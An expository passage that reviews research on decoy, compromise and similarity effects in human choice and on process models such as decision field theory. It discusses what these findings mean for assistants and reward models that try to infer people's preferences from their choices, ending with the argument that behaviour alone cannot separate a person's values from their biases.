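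The effect was smaller when the same people chose from both menus. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Excluding the few choices of a decoy, students changed their answers 109 times. Of those changes, 69 fitted the attraction effect and 40 went the opposite way, so much of the switching was ordinary inconsistency. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

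Simonson tested the compromise effect on 372 marketing students. A product's share of choices rose by 17.5 percentage points on average when it was the middle option. The effect was especially clear for calculators, which had between 8 and 40 functions and were more likely to need repair the more functions they had. The 16-function calculator got 48% of choices when the others had 8 and 24 functions, but 26% when the others had 24 and 32.

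Fixed tastes don't easily explain this compromise effect, though they can explain some others. Suppose each student has an ideal number of functions and likes a calculator less the further it is from that ideal. Students who chose 16 functions from the first menu of 8, 16 and 24 would choose 16 again from the second menu of 16, 24 and 32. Those who chose 8 from the first menu would switch to 16, the smallest number available on the second. The 16-function calculator should therefore have received at least 48% of the choices on the second menu, unless the two groups of students had very different tastes.

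Simonson also told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify what they had picked. This made the attraction effect about 17 points larger on average, while the compromise effect hardly changed. Annotators who have to explain their ratings are in a similar position.

In experiments published in 1991, Wedell gave each person pairs of menus with the same main gambles but different decoys, each meant to favour one gamble, its target. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, report that people chose the target on both menus in about 15% to 20% of pairs, and that they mostly chose the same gamble both times. Since people also switch by accident, Hao and Lewis calculate what share of all switches went towards the target. This share was about 75% in Wedell's data, compared with the roughly 50% expected if decoys had no effect.

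### Rescue plans, prisoners and boots

Hao and Lewis wanted to know whether decoys also influence moral choices. They turned Wedell's gambles into plans for rescuing people after a hurricane. One plan has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and another has a 30% chance of saving 33. The third plan is a decoy for one of them, such as a 40% chance of saving 22 people or a 25% chance of saving 33.

They first repeated the gambles with 150 students and then gave the rescue plans to 51 others. Students reversed in 17% to 23% of the gamble pairs and 11% to 14% of the rescue pairs, depending on the decoy. These rates mean little by themselves, because students reversed about as often (17% and 16%) with control decoys that were worse than both main options. The direction of the reversals is more informative. With decoys that were worse than the target on one attribute, 66% of reversals in the gambles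 and 84% in the rescue plans went towards the target, compared with 45% and 33% with the control decoys.

In the gambles, students who reversed more often also chose gambles with higher expected values, which fits the view that decoys help people estimate. There was no such link in the rescue plans, perhaps because nearly everyone did well on them.

Some students may have treated the rescue plans as arithmetic problems, so Hao and Lewis wrote further dilemmas, most of which described at least one attribute in words. In one, a sheriff must release a prisoner from an overcrowded jail. The candidates include a man who robbed a child to help his own sick child and a man who robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet. The decoy for the first man robbed a child to help a sick parent.

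The researchers gave these dilemmas to 475 people, who saw the two versions of each on consecutive days. They then gave a revised set to 456 people, who saw both versions in one session. The table shows the share of reversals that went towards the target, for decoys that were worse on one attribute.

| Dilemma | Trade-off | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan | Lives saved or chance of success | 59% | 70% |
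| Unavoidable car accident | Severity of an injury or its probability | 79% | 62% |
| Medical delivery | Speed or pollution | 68% | 89% |
| Prisoner release | Motive or risk of reoffending | 63% | 54% |
| Prisoner release | Motive or victim's age | 54% | 61% |
| Buying a laptop | Price or treatment of workers | 43% | 93% |
| Buying boots | Price or treatment of workers | 24% | 82% |

Hao and Lewis changed the laptops and boots most for the second study. They widened the price gap because the prices in the first study may have been too close together to offset differences in how companies treated their workers. A decoy has little room to shift people's choices when one main option is already much more popular than the other.

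The high percentages in the second study are based on few reversals. People chose consistently in about 80% of pairs, reversed towards the target in about 10%, and reversed away from it in about 5%. They probably remembered their earlier answers. Memory may also have affected the first study, where the overall shares showed a clear attraction effect on the first day and none on the second. Telling people in advance that some options would be worse than others in every respect made no difference.

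Hao and Lewis also dropped two dilemmas from the main analysis because too many people chose the decoy. In one, about the rescue of a single survivor, over 40% did, so these people clearly did not see it as inferior. Someone who thinks that robbery for a sick parent is more excusable than robbery for a sick child would see the researchers' target as the decoy, and vice versa.

One study tested how much differences in people's rankings matter by simulating 500 people, using rankings from a separate survey of 57 students. The simulation reproduced much of the variation between dilemmas, though it predicted too many reversals away from the target. Such differences are a problem for a learner that tries to subtract decoy effects, because when an attribute has no agreed order, the learner has to know a person's values before it can tell which option is the decoy.

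### Pictures, films and rectangles

In 2014, two groups of researchers questioned whether the attraction effect occurs when options are not described in numbers. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reports that the effect disappeared in experiments by Frederick, Lee and Baskin when pictures of varying haziness replaced a television's quality score, such as 5.5 out of 10. The effect also tended to be absent when people tasted drinks or read descriptions without numbers. Yang and Lynn reached similar conclusions from their own replication attempts. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues extended these doubts to more naturalistic choices, and Spektor and colleagues report that experiments with films found no robust context effects.

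The decoy effect can reverse depending on how the options are laid out. When people look for the largest of three rectangles, a decoy usually makes them more likely to choose the target if the rectangles are in a row and less likely if they form a triangle. In ordinary product tables, people show attraction and compromise effects when each product has its own row, but when each has its own column, the attraction effect is weak or absent and the compromise effect reverses, even though the information is identical.

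Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that many of the failed experiments had not met the conditions for the effect. According to Rath and colleagues' summary of the reply, the effect weakens when people already strongly prefer one main option, cannot easily see that the decoy is worse than the target, weigh the attributes very differently from one another, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. The reply is reasonable, but it greatly limits where a strong effect can be expected, since at least one of these circumstances applies to many everyday choices.

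Rath and colleagues tested the condition that people must see that the decoy is worse. They suspected that rectangles make poor decoys because people who compare areas rank the decoy below both main options. So they used star shapes instead and asked people which one would need the least extra sand to fill out into a square. When the stars were shown in pairs, people were 18 percentage points more accurate at comparing the decoy with the target than with the competitor, compared with a difference of about 9 points for rectangles.

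They then showed three stars in a triangle, the layout that had reversed the effect before. Their measure takes the target's share of the choices that went to either main option and averages it over the two decoy positions:

RST = ½ [T₁ / (T₁ + C₁) + T₂ / (T₂ + C₂)].

T₁ and C₁ count choices of the target and competitor when the decoy favours one main option, and T₂ and C₂ count them when it favours the other. The measure calculated from these counts is 0.5 when there is no effect, and 0.59 in the running example. Stars, which made the decoy clearer, gave 0.536, while rectangles in the same triangular layout gave 0.501. The clearer decoy therefore restored the effect, but only to a modest size. Neither test of the triangular layout, with stars or with rectangles, had a preregistered plan.

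Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, offer a different explanation of the failures with pictures. They distinguish attributes that people see as amounts, such as the size of a bottle, from attributes such as colour and shape. In one experiment, about 1,500 people chose between a large, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. Adding a partly filled large bottle raised the full large bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding a partly filled small one raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. Participants didn't need to read any numbers, and the gains were much larger than those in the original experiments.

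In choices involving colours and shapes, decoys made people less likely to choose the target. For example, 40.3% of people choosing an arrow sign for a garden gate picked the target when there were two signs, but only 31.5% did when there was also a distorted arrow in similar colours. Only 0.2% of those who saw the distorted arrow chose it. Adding a badly spaced company logo reduced the share of a well-spaced logo in the same typeface from 55% to 46%. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people may group the two similar options together, so that the bad one spoils their impression of the good one.

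### Why a two-option baseline can mislead

The arrow and logo experiments compared menus of two options with menus of three, which creates two problems. One is substitution, where the new option draws some choices away from the others, often from the one it resembles. If the third beer attracts buyers who would otherwise have bought B, losing them can hide an attraction effect on everyone else. Substitution cannot explain the result for the arrows, though, because almost nobody chose the decoy.

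The other problem is that adding any third option can change how people choose. Suppose a third beer of any kind makes 12% of shoppers give up on comparing quality and buy the cheaper beer, B. Half of them would have bought B anyway, so if A and B started at 50% each, B would rise to 56% whichever decoy the shop added. A researcher who tested only B's decoy would report an attraction effect of six points, and one who tested only A's would report a reversed effect of the same size. Comparing the two three-beer menus with each other would correctly show no attraction effect.

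Brendl and colleagues tested a decoy for each size of olive oil, so a general drift towards one size cannot explain those results. For the signs and logos, they tested a decoy for only one of the main options. A drift towards the more popular option can't explain both reversals, because the target was the less popular sign but the more popular logo. Still, testing a decoy for the other sign and the other logo would have strengthened the evidence.

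Simonson avoided substitution differently, by having students choose between two calculator batteries while also reading about a third that was unavailable. Each battery's share was 26 points higher when the unavailable battery made it the middle option.

How strong the overall evidence looks depends on the baseline. *Where are the context effects?* reports a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. All three effects reliably changed the shares of the original options relative to each other, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly affected an option's share of all choices. An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys violated IIA throughout but violated regularity only when they favoured the higher-quality brand. So there is good evidence that the odds between two options depend on the menu,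 but weaker evidence for a rise in the target's own share, the effect that pooled tastes cannot explain.

### Wine in British supermarkets

Laboratory menus also offer far fewer options than most store shelves. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the attraction effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They took prices from the sales records and measured quality by ratings on Vivino, a wine review site. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper, the other had better ratings, and neither was much more popular.

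The records did not list what was on the shelves, so the researchers treated all the wines a shop sold on one day as that day's menu. They kept menus of 5 to 20 wines and checked whether either wine in a pair was both cheaper and better than the average of the remaining wines. Shoppers split about evenly between the two when neither met this condition, and when one did, its share rose by roughly one percentage point.

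The shift in log-odds was 0.08 when the cheaper wine had the advantage and 0.04 when the better-rated one did, compared with 0.37 in the running example. The wine effect was stronger when a larger share of the wines on the shelf were inferior to the target. It was much stronger among people who seldom bought wine, while frequent buyers showed little or no effect. Frequent buyers may know what they like, or may buy the same bottle out of habit.

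The one-point figure is probably not a good estimate of a well-placed decoy's effect. A wine so bad that nobody bought it would be missing from the inferred menu, and the average of a dozen wines is a much vaguer comparison than one inferior neighbour. There was also no random assignment, so a shop whose other wines are expensive and poorly rated may differ from other shops in other ways, including its customers. Even so, the result suggests that a large laboratory effect can almost disappear when people choose from a full shelf. Devine and colleagues also cite a large field experiment on a flight-booking site that found no attraction effect among recommended flights, although other researchers have reported context effects at an online diamond retailer.

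### Annotators and long texts

No experiment described so far asked people to choose among long pieces of writing. An annotator comparing three 400-word chatbot answers has no quality scores to read. She has to judge for herself how accurate, clear and complete each answer is, and other annotators may weigh those qualities differently. Dominance is therefore hard to see. If one answer is identical to another except for an added error in the fourth paragraph, she may miss the error. Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less in complicated choices because it is harder to notice.

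The attraction effect is therefore likely to be weak for long texts in general. It should be stronger when an annotator can quickly see that one answer is a worse version of another, for example because it stops halfway through, or when the annotation tool displays scores for each answer. Hao and Lewis found the effect without using numbers, but their options were prisoners, each described in a single line with two attributes. Annotators who rarely deal with a topic may be more susceptible than experts, as occasional wine buyers were. The effect could also reverse if a clumsy answer makes a good answer in the same style look worse.

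The similarity effect may be the bigger concern. Spektor and colleagues find that it occurs even when attributes are vague and time is short, whereas attraction and compromise effects appear only when attributes are clear and people have time to think. Their explanation is that a rough impression of the options is enough to notice that two are alike, but not that one is slightly worse. Two nearly identical answers in a list may therefore split the support of annotators who like that kind of answer, as "cat" and "feline" did in the pet example.

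According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, context affects people's choices more than it affects the prices they say they would pay. Scoring each answer separately resembles naming a price, so annotators may be less sensitive to decoys when they score answers this way than when they pick the best one from a list.

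### An experiment with lists of answers

These expectations are extrapolations from studies of beers, gambles and rectangles, but an experiment could test them. Researchers would start with pairs of answers that divide annotators about evenly, such as a thorough answer and a brief one. They would create a decoy for each answer by making a copy worse in one respect, perhaps by removing a necessary step. They would check the decoys in pairwise comparisons, as Rath and colleagues did with shapes. Annotators should nearly always prefer an answer to its own decoy, but divide more evenly between that decoy and the other original answer.

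Annotators would then see the two main answers with one of two decoys, assigned at random. Comparing choices between these two lists would measure the attraction effect without a two-option baseline. Another group would see only the main answers, to show whether adding a decoy raises the target's share. The researchers should randomise the order of the answers and test both side-by-side and stacked layouts, since layout matters a lot in tables. If the same annotators see both lists, the sessions should be weeks apart, with many other tasks in between.

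The experiment has to be large enough to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, each list would need about 120 independent judgments if the effect were as large as in the running example, about 760 if it were as large as with the star shapes, and about 9,800 if each decoy moved its target by only one point. Each list would need more in practice, because judgments of the same pair of answers, or by the same annotator, are not fully independent.

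Half of the lists should also show a score for each answer's accuracy and clarity. If decoys work only on those lists, designers could avoid most of the problem by hiding the scores. If decoys also work on plain text, and annotators had noticed what was wrong with the decoy, the laboratory results apply to the kind of data that reward models learn from. If adding the decoy makes annotators choose the target less often, a learner that subtracted the usual attraction effect would make its estimates worse.

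A similar design would test the compromise effect. Researchers could write five answers to one question, from 50 words to 800, and show them three at a time, as Simonson did with calculators. An annotator with a fixed ideal length would choose the 100-word answer at least as often when it is the shortest of the three as when it is in the middle. If annotators choose it less often when it is the shortest, they are judging length partly by the other answers shown.

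## What decision field theory says about where the effects arise

Even a well-run experiment on lists of answers would show only how far a decoy moves people's choices, not when in the decision it does so. How much Dana cares about price and quality may stay the same at every shelf, and the decoy may push her towards B only while she compares the beers. A learner could then try to keep what she cares about and discard the decoy's effect. But if the decoy changes how much she cares about price, there may be no separate effect to discard. Psychologists have built models of the steps in a choice that might distinguish these cases. Multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT) was the first to produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects from a single set of mechanisms.

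### How a preference builds up

Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, describe a buyer whose attention moves back and forth between attributes. While she thinks about price, the cheaper options gain a little and the others lose. When she turns to quality, the better options gain. These small changes add up until she runs out of time or one option reaches a threshold. Two equations describe the process:

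P(t+1) = S P(t) + V(t+1)

V(t) = C M W(t) + noise.

P(t) lists how strongly she prefers each option at step t, and V(t) lists the new input each option receives at that step. M is a table of how good each option seems to her on each attribute. W(t) is her attention, which is 1 for the attribute she is considering and 0 for the other. C is the contrast, which subtracts the average score of the other options from each option's score. The noise stands for minor attributes, such as the label on the bottle.

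The feedback, S, sets how much of each earlier preference survives to the next step and how much a strong preference for one option lowers the preference for another. This inhibition is stronger between options that are more alike. The starting point P(0) can represent habit, but Roe and colleagues set it to zero for unfamiliar choices.

M and the average of W look like values, because they represent how good Dana thinks each beer is and how much each attribute matters to her. C and S look like parts of her decision process. Roe and colleagues show that if S is zero, attention stays fixed at its average, and there is no noise, then the model ranks options by a weighted sum of their attribute scores. A designer who wanted to correct for context effects could therefore fit the whole model to someone's choices and keep only that weighted sum.

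The division is not entirely clean, though. Roe and colleagues point out that advertisers try to draw attention to the attributes that favour their products. If Dana thinks mostly about price because the shop has printed it in large type, her average attention reflects the shop's interests as well as hers.

### The attraction effect in numbers

Suppose A scores 1 for cheapness and 3 for quality, while B scores 3 and 1. If one unit is worth 40 cents or 10 rating points, these are the two beers of the running example. The decoy scores 2.5 and 0.5, so it is a $2.00 beer rated 45, slightly worse than B on both attributes. Dana thinks about price half the time and quality the other half.

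| Beer | Input while she thinks about price | Input while she thinks about quality | Average input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Decoy | 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.50 |

For example, A's first input is its cheapness score, 1, minus the average of 3 and 2.5, which is 2.75. The decoy raises A's and B's average inputs by the same amount, so the contrast alone does not favour either.

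Now suppose that each preference keeps 90% of its strength from one step to the next. An average input of 0.25 then settles at a preference of 2.5, where the 10% lost at each step equals the 0.25 gained. Without inhibition, A and B would both settle there and the decoy would settle at −5. But B and the decoy are similar, so suppose they inhibit each other with a strength of 0.05. A is too different from either to be involved. The average preferences settle where

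A = 0.9A + 0.25

B = 0.9B − 0.05D + 0.25

D = 0.9D − 0.05B − 0.5.

The solution gives preferences of 2.5 for A, 6.67 for B and −8.33 for the decoy. Because the decoy's preference and its link to B are both negative, the decoy adds about 0.42 to B's preference at each step, which is more than B's own input. Without the decoy, the average inputs of A and B are both zero, so they tie.

B's average lead grows from 0.7 after 10 steps to 1.8 after 20, and eventually reaches 4.2. Dana's attention shifts at random, so B is not always ahead when she has to choose. If those shifts are the only source of randomness, she picks B about 54% of the time after 10 steps, 61% after 20 and just under 75% in the long run.

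The same mechanism explains why the type of decoy matters. Inhibition weakens with distance, so a decoy much worse than its target raises the target's share less. In Roe and colleagues' simulations, a nearby decoy raised the target's share from 55% to 65%, and a distant one left it at 55%. A frequency decoy for B, such as the $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, is closer to A than a range decoy is, so it slightly boosts A as well as B. This fits the weaker effect Huber and colleagues found for frequency decoys.

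### Different sources for the other two effects

The similarity effect arises because attention shifts between attributes. If the third beer is the near-copy of B at $1.75, Dana's preference for both cheap beers grows whenever she thinks about price, and her preference for A grows whenever she thinks about quality. The two cheap beers therefore split the choices she makes mainly on price, while A keeps the ones she makes mainly on quality. In one of Roe and colleagues' simulations, an option was chosen over its rival 55% to 45% when only those two were available. When a near-copy of that option was added, its share fell to 25% and the rival's to 35%.

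For the compromise effect, suppose the third beer is the $3.40 one with a rating of 90. All three beers have the same weighted sum, so their average preferences stay at zero, and the effect comes from random swings in preference. When preference for the middle beer rises, it lowers preference for both neighbours, so the middle beer tends to beat both at once. When preference for an extreme beer rises, it lowers preference for the middle one but hardly affects the beer at the other end. In a simulation where every pair split evenly, the middle option got 48% of choices and the extremes got 27% and 25%.

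This makes the process harder to remove. Setting the inhibition to zero eliminates the attraction and compromise effects but strengthens the similarity effect. To remove the similarity effect too, the designer has to hold attention at its average. That would be a mistake if Dana really wants a cheap beer on some evenings and a good one on others, because her changing attention would then be part of what she wants.

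Roe and colleagues' model produced all three effects across large regions of the noise and inhibition settings they tried. They compared the model only with the direction of earlier results, because the earlier experiments were too small for a close fit to the data.

### Does more time make the effects stronger?

MDFT predicts that the attraction and compromise effects grow as people deliberate, while the similarity effect stays about the same. Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, tested the first part of this prediction with 162 students. They saw three products for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds, then had to choose as quickly as possible after the information disappeared. The attraction effect appeared only at 4 seconds or longer, and the compromise effect only at 6 and 8 seconds.

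Decision field theory predicts this result, but other models could too. Students chose the dominated decoy 19% of the time when they had 2 seconds to look, and 6% when they had 8 seconds. With only 2 seconds, many probably did not have time to notice that the decoy was worse. Roe and colleagues had warned that guessing under time pressure could produce the same pattern.

*Fast then Slow* reports evidence against the prediction. In two experiments, people had an incentive to choose quickly and could revise their choice later. The attraction effect first rose and then fell, and with enough time people almost entirely stopped responding to the decoy. In the worked example, by contrast, B's lead grows and then levels off. The later fall in the experiments suggests that the decoy gives people a quick answer that they replace once they have worked out a better one. Where that happens, a learner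 could give more weight to the later choice. But the result may depend on the incentives, and Dana's choice between two beers may not have a better answer to work out.

The model also predicts how the effects correlate across individuals. Strong inhibition increases the attraction and compromise effects and reduces the similarity effect, so people who show one of the first two should tend to show the other, and less of the third. *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice* (Dumbalska, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in 189 people. The attraction and compromise effects had a correlation of 0.72, and the similarity effect had a correlation of −0.46 with the attraction effect and −0.59 with the compromise effect. However, Dumbalska and colleagues explain these correlations with a model that has no inhibition.

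Response times could provide a more direct test, because the number of steps in the model should correspond to how long a person takes to choose. Hancock found only a weak correlation between the two. In practice, the model's time setting had much the same effect as the scale in a logit model, which multiplies every score and so determines how consistently people choose the higher-scoring option. A fitted model may therefore assign many deliberation steps to someone who merely chose consistently, and Hancock urges caution in interpreting the fitted number of steps.

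### Can a rejected option help its neighbour?

The most disputed part of MDFT is the boost that B receives from the decoy's negative preference. Inhibition usually means that an active unit suppresses another. A unit with no activity should have no effect on its neighbours, and it is hard to see how a unit with negative activity could excite them. In the worked example, if preferences cannot fall below zero, the decoy stays at zero, A and B both settle at 2.5, and the attraction effect disappears.

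A defender of the theory can reply that zero is only a resting level, so an option below it would suppress its neighbour less than usual and the neighbour would rise. This works if the links carry each option's departure from its resting level. If they carry the activity itself, a weak decoy suppresses B slightly and never raises it above the level it would reach without the decoy.

A related dispute concerned the model's stability. *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice* (2010) compared MDFT in detail with a rival model and argued that MDFT could favour an option over one that dominated it. Supporters of MDFT replied that this is less of a problem if a choice ends when the first option reaches a threshold. In *Postscript*, Usher, Tsetsos and Chater (2010) accepted that this rule makes the model more stable and such violations less likely.

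Marius Usher and James McClelland's rival model, the leaky competing accumulator, also has shifting attention and competing preferences, but every option inhibits every other equally and no preference falls below zero. The attraction effect comes instead from loss aversion, the tendency to give disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size.

As a simplified example, suppose Dana compares each beer with both others, one attribute at a time. A's advantages add up to 4.5 and its disadvantages to 3.5, because both other beers are much cheaper. B's advantages add up to 3 and its disadvantages to 2, because only A has a higher rating. If she counts advantages and disadvantages equally, A and B tie at 1. If disadvantages count double, A scores −2.5 and B scores −1, so B wins.

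In MDFT, the decoy acts after Dana has evaluated the beers, whereas in the leaky competing accumulator it acts through the evaluation itself, which gives losses extra weight. This makes the effect harder to dismiss as a quirk of the decision process, since someone may sincerely mind a loss more than she enjoys an equal gain. The method described earlier for choosing an unconscious patient's treatment sets loss aversion to a neutral value, but a patient who dreads losing her sight might object.

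A third model, the linear ballistic accumulator, drops inhibition and moment-to-moment changes of attention. Comparisons between the options give each one a steady speed, and the first to reach the threshold is chosen. The model is easier to fit to data, but Tsetsos, Chater and Usher (2015) argue in *Examining the mechanisms underlying contextual preference reversal* that it depends on a fine balance between two opposing factors, which small changes to the options can upset.

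### All three effects from relative coding

Dumbalska and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, in which people never register an attribute on a fixed scale. They register how far it lies above or below the average of what is on offer. An option's score on one attribute is

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − average − c) / s)).

Here v is the option's value on that attribute, the average is taken over every option on the menu, c is a bias and s sets how gradual the response is. The curve is S-shaped and steepest near the average, so differences in value there change the score most. The person weights the score for each attribute, adds up the weighted scores for each option, and chooses among the options by applying a logit rule to the totals.

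In the worked example, let c be 0 and s be 0.5, with equal weights. A and B both total 0.50 when they are the only options. Adding the decoy lowers the average quality on the shelf, so B is less far below average and its quality score rises from 0.12 to 0.27. A's quality score rises only from 0.88 to 0.95, because A is already on the flat part of the curve. The decoy also makes the shelf cheaper on average, which lowers both beers' price scores slightly. B's total becomes 0.56 and A's becomes 0.52, so the decoy favors B even without inhibition or deliberation.

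To test the idea, the researchers asked people to estimate the monthly rents of houses from photographs. The same people then ranked sets of three houses by how good a deal each was. Each set had a cheap house, a better but more expensive one, and a third that could have almost any combination of price and quality. This let the researchers map how an added option shifts choices across nearly the whole range of price and quality.

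A single pattern accounted for about 95% of the variation in the map. Inferior options generally helped the house they resembled, and superior ones generally hurt it. The model reproduced this closely. In the model, the compromise and similarity effects are by-products that appear when the response to better options differs in strength from the response to worse ones. That would explain why these two effects are less dependable. The similarity effect was not significant on average, and only 22% of participants showed all three effects in the usual direction.

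Two related models, which also evaluate options relative to one another but use different formulas, fitted the choices equally well. The researchers could not compare their model with MDFT because people ranked the houses in sequence, which made response times unsuitable for modelling. The map had a similar shape on fast and slow trials, which does not support a process that builds up over time, though people chose their own pace.

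### Effects that survive experience

Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found context effects when people judged the sizes of rectangles. Taste does not determine which rectangle is largest, so an effect in this task must come from how people compare the options. This is a good reason to think that comparison alone can produce context effects, but it may not produce all of them when people choose between beers. Later results also varied with how the rectangles were laid out.

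If the effects arise while people construct a preference, they should fade once people know what they like. Liu and Trueblood tested this with 199 online workers who chose between counting jobs. One job might be to count the circles among 12 shapes four times, and another to count them among 24 shapes twice. In some parts of the experiment, people had to do the job they picked, so they could find out whether they minded long jobs more than difficult ones.

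The context effects did not disappear with experience. This counts against treating a choice that changes with the menu as proof that the person has no settled preference, as people who think learners should ask again tend to do. Liu and Trueblood suggest that people learned how much weight to give length and difficulty but still compared the jobs with one another. This is close to MDFT, in which the weights are stable but the process that uses them depends on the menu.

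However, the effects were the reverse of the usual ones, so decoys made people less likely to choose their targets. If a learner had fitted standard MDFT to these workers' choices and removed the expected boost, its estimates would have moved further from the workers' preferences.

The process may also change the weights. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (2016) found that people who had chosen a dominating option from a menu with a decoy were later less prone to the compromise effect than people who had chosen the same option from a pair. One explanation is that the decoy helped them learn how much they cared about each attribute. If Dana buys B because of a decoy and concludes that she cares about price, her later choices will show a stable weight on price that the decoy helped to create.

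### Machines that choose by the model

Some AI researchers have already built MDFT into artificial agents. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) used a grid on which an agent moves towards a goal. Each step carries a small penalty, and certain squares, moves and colours carry large penalties that the agent is not told about. It infers these hidden penalties from demonstrations by an agent that tries to avoid them. It then uses MDFT to trade off the competing objectives, and its attention moves between them as Dana's does between price and quality.

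Glazier and colleagues want human-like trade-offs so that an agent could either act as people do or anticipate people's decisions and alert them when their reasoning goes wrong. The first use reproduces context effects, while the second helps correct them. The design allows both because it stores the penalties separately from the process that weighs them, so a designer could keep the penalties and replace MDFT with an ordinary calculation of total reward.

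But the agent learns with the logit choice model, not MDFT, applying it to whole paths with each path's reward as its score. If the demonstrators were people who chose as MDFT describes, their context effects could end up in the inferred penalties. Running MDFT on those penalties would then count the effects twice, and removing MDFT would still leave the effects that are in the penalties.

*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combines a fast component, which relies on past experience, with a slow one, which uses MDFT. The paper measures how human-like the system's paths are by comparing them with paths that MDFT generated. This test favors a system that contains MDFT, and it can't show whether people would take the same paths.

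### Keeping the weights

A designer who accepts that the effects come from the process may want to keep only the weights, but those weights depend on which model the designer fitted. Suppose Dana buys A and B about equally often from the shelf with the $2.00 decoy, and the learner has no other data. The table shows the weights that three models give, with the same settings as before for inhibition and relative coding.

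| Model | Weight on quality | Worth of A's 20 extra rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with no context effect | 50% | $0.80 |
| Relative coding | 52% | $0.88 |
| MDFT | 58% | $1.10 |

MDFT attributes a large boost to the decoy, so it needs a fairly high weight on quality to explain how often Dana bought A. The weighted sum doesn't adjust for the decoy. All three learners fit the choices Dana actually made, but if A later costs $1.00 more than B, the one that keeps the MDFT weights will buy A and the other two will buy B.

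Choices from the shelf with only A and B would help, because an even split there implies equal weights under all three models. But adding a model in which losses of money count more than losses of quality brings back the disagreement. If disadvantages in price count double but disadvantages in quality do not, an even split between A and B means that 60% of the weight is on quality.

Better predictions won't necessarily identify the right process either. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated people who followed five different choice rules, including the linear ballistic accumulator, and trained machine-learning models to predict their choices. Flexible models that assumed little about the form of the rule generally predicted better than models that assumed a particular form. A learner can therefore predict someone's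 choices well without representing the steps that produced them, and its predictions don't identify which weights it should keep. The simulated people chose between only two options at a time, so the study did not test decoy effects.

Even a learner with the right process model might end up with the wrong weights. In the experiment with houses, Dumbalska and colleagues chose the two main houses to be equally good deals by each person's own estimates, and paid people for choosing consistently with those estimates. People still preferred the better, more expensive house about 70% of the time. The model could fit this only by giving extra weight to quality. That extra weight was a mistake by the standard people were paid to follow, and it may have arisen because estimating rents had focused their attention on quality. A learner that removed the relative coding but kept the weights would have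 preserved this mistake.

The process itself may also be worth keeping. Howes and colleagues argue that comparisons improve uncertain estimates. Their argument applies to any model with a contrast step, so deleting that step could discard information that Dana was right to use.

A cautious designer could fit several models and have the assistant act only when they agree. In Dana's case, all three models imply that the assistant should buy A if it costs 70 cents more than B, and B if A costs $1.20 more. If the difference is between 80 cents and $1.10, the models disagree, and the assistant should ask her.

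## Whether choice data can separate values from bias

Three models of Dana's choices all fitted her purchases but put different weights on quality. More data can rule out some such models. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of how a person behaves does not reveal what she wants.

### Four accounts of the same purchases

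Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two parts. A reward function R represents what she wants, and a planner p, which includes any biases, turns those wants into behaviour. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer gives no new information.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the person wants.

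Suppose that Dana, over many visits, buys beers in the proportions of the running example. These four accounts all predict her purchases exactly.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant should buy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally, on every shelf | A decoy shifts her log-odds by 0.37 towards its target | Either A or B |
| Whichever beer beats a decoy, by 0.37 | No bias | B beside B's decoy, A beside A's |
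| A more than B by 2, on every shelf | She leans towards B by 2, or by 2.37 or 1.63 when a decoy is present | A |
| The reverse of the second account | She favours whatever she likes least | The decoy, if there is one |

The first two accounts are the serious ones. Suppose the shop takes five cents off A while B's decoy is on the shelf, and the discount affects Dana's choice less than the decoy does. The assistant should buy A under the first account and B under the second.

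### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits Dana can generate her whole policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Some absurd pairs come close to that limit. In one, she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, all she wants in each situation is to do exactly what she does. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity even to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

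We can't use simplicity to choose between the first two accounts of Dana either. Both programs need scores for the beers, the number 0.37 and a rule for when to apply it. They differ in whether they store the rule with her biases or her wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones. It has to state how strong each bias is and explain why anchoring seems to affect the price of chocolate more than that of wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality that differ between cultures and change within one person. The length of an account written as a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible account would be the shortest. But picking a language for that reason would require already knowing which account was sensible.

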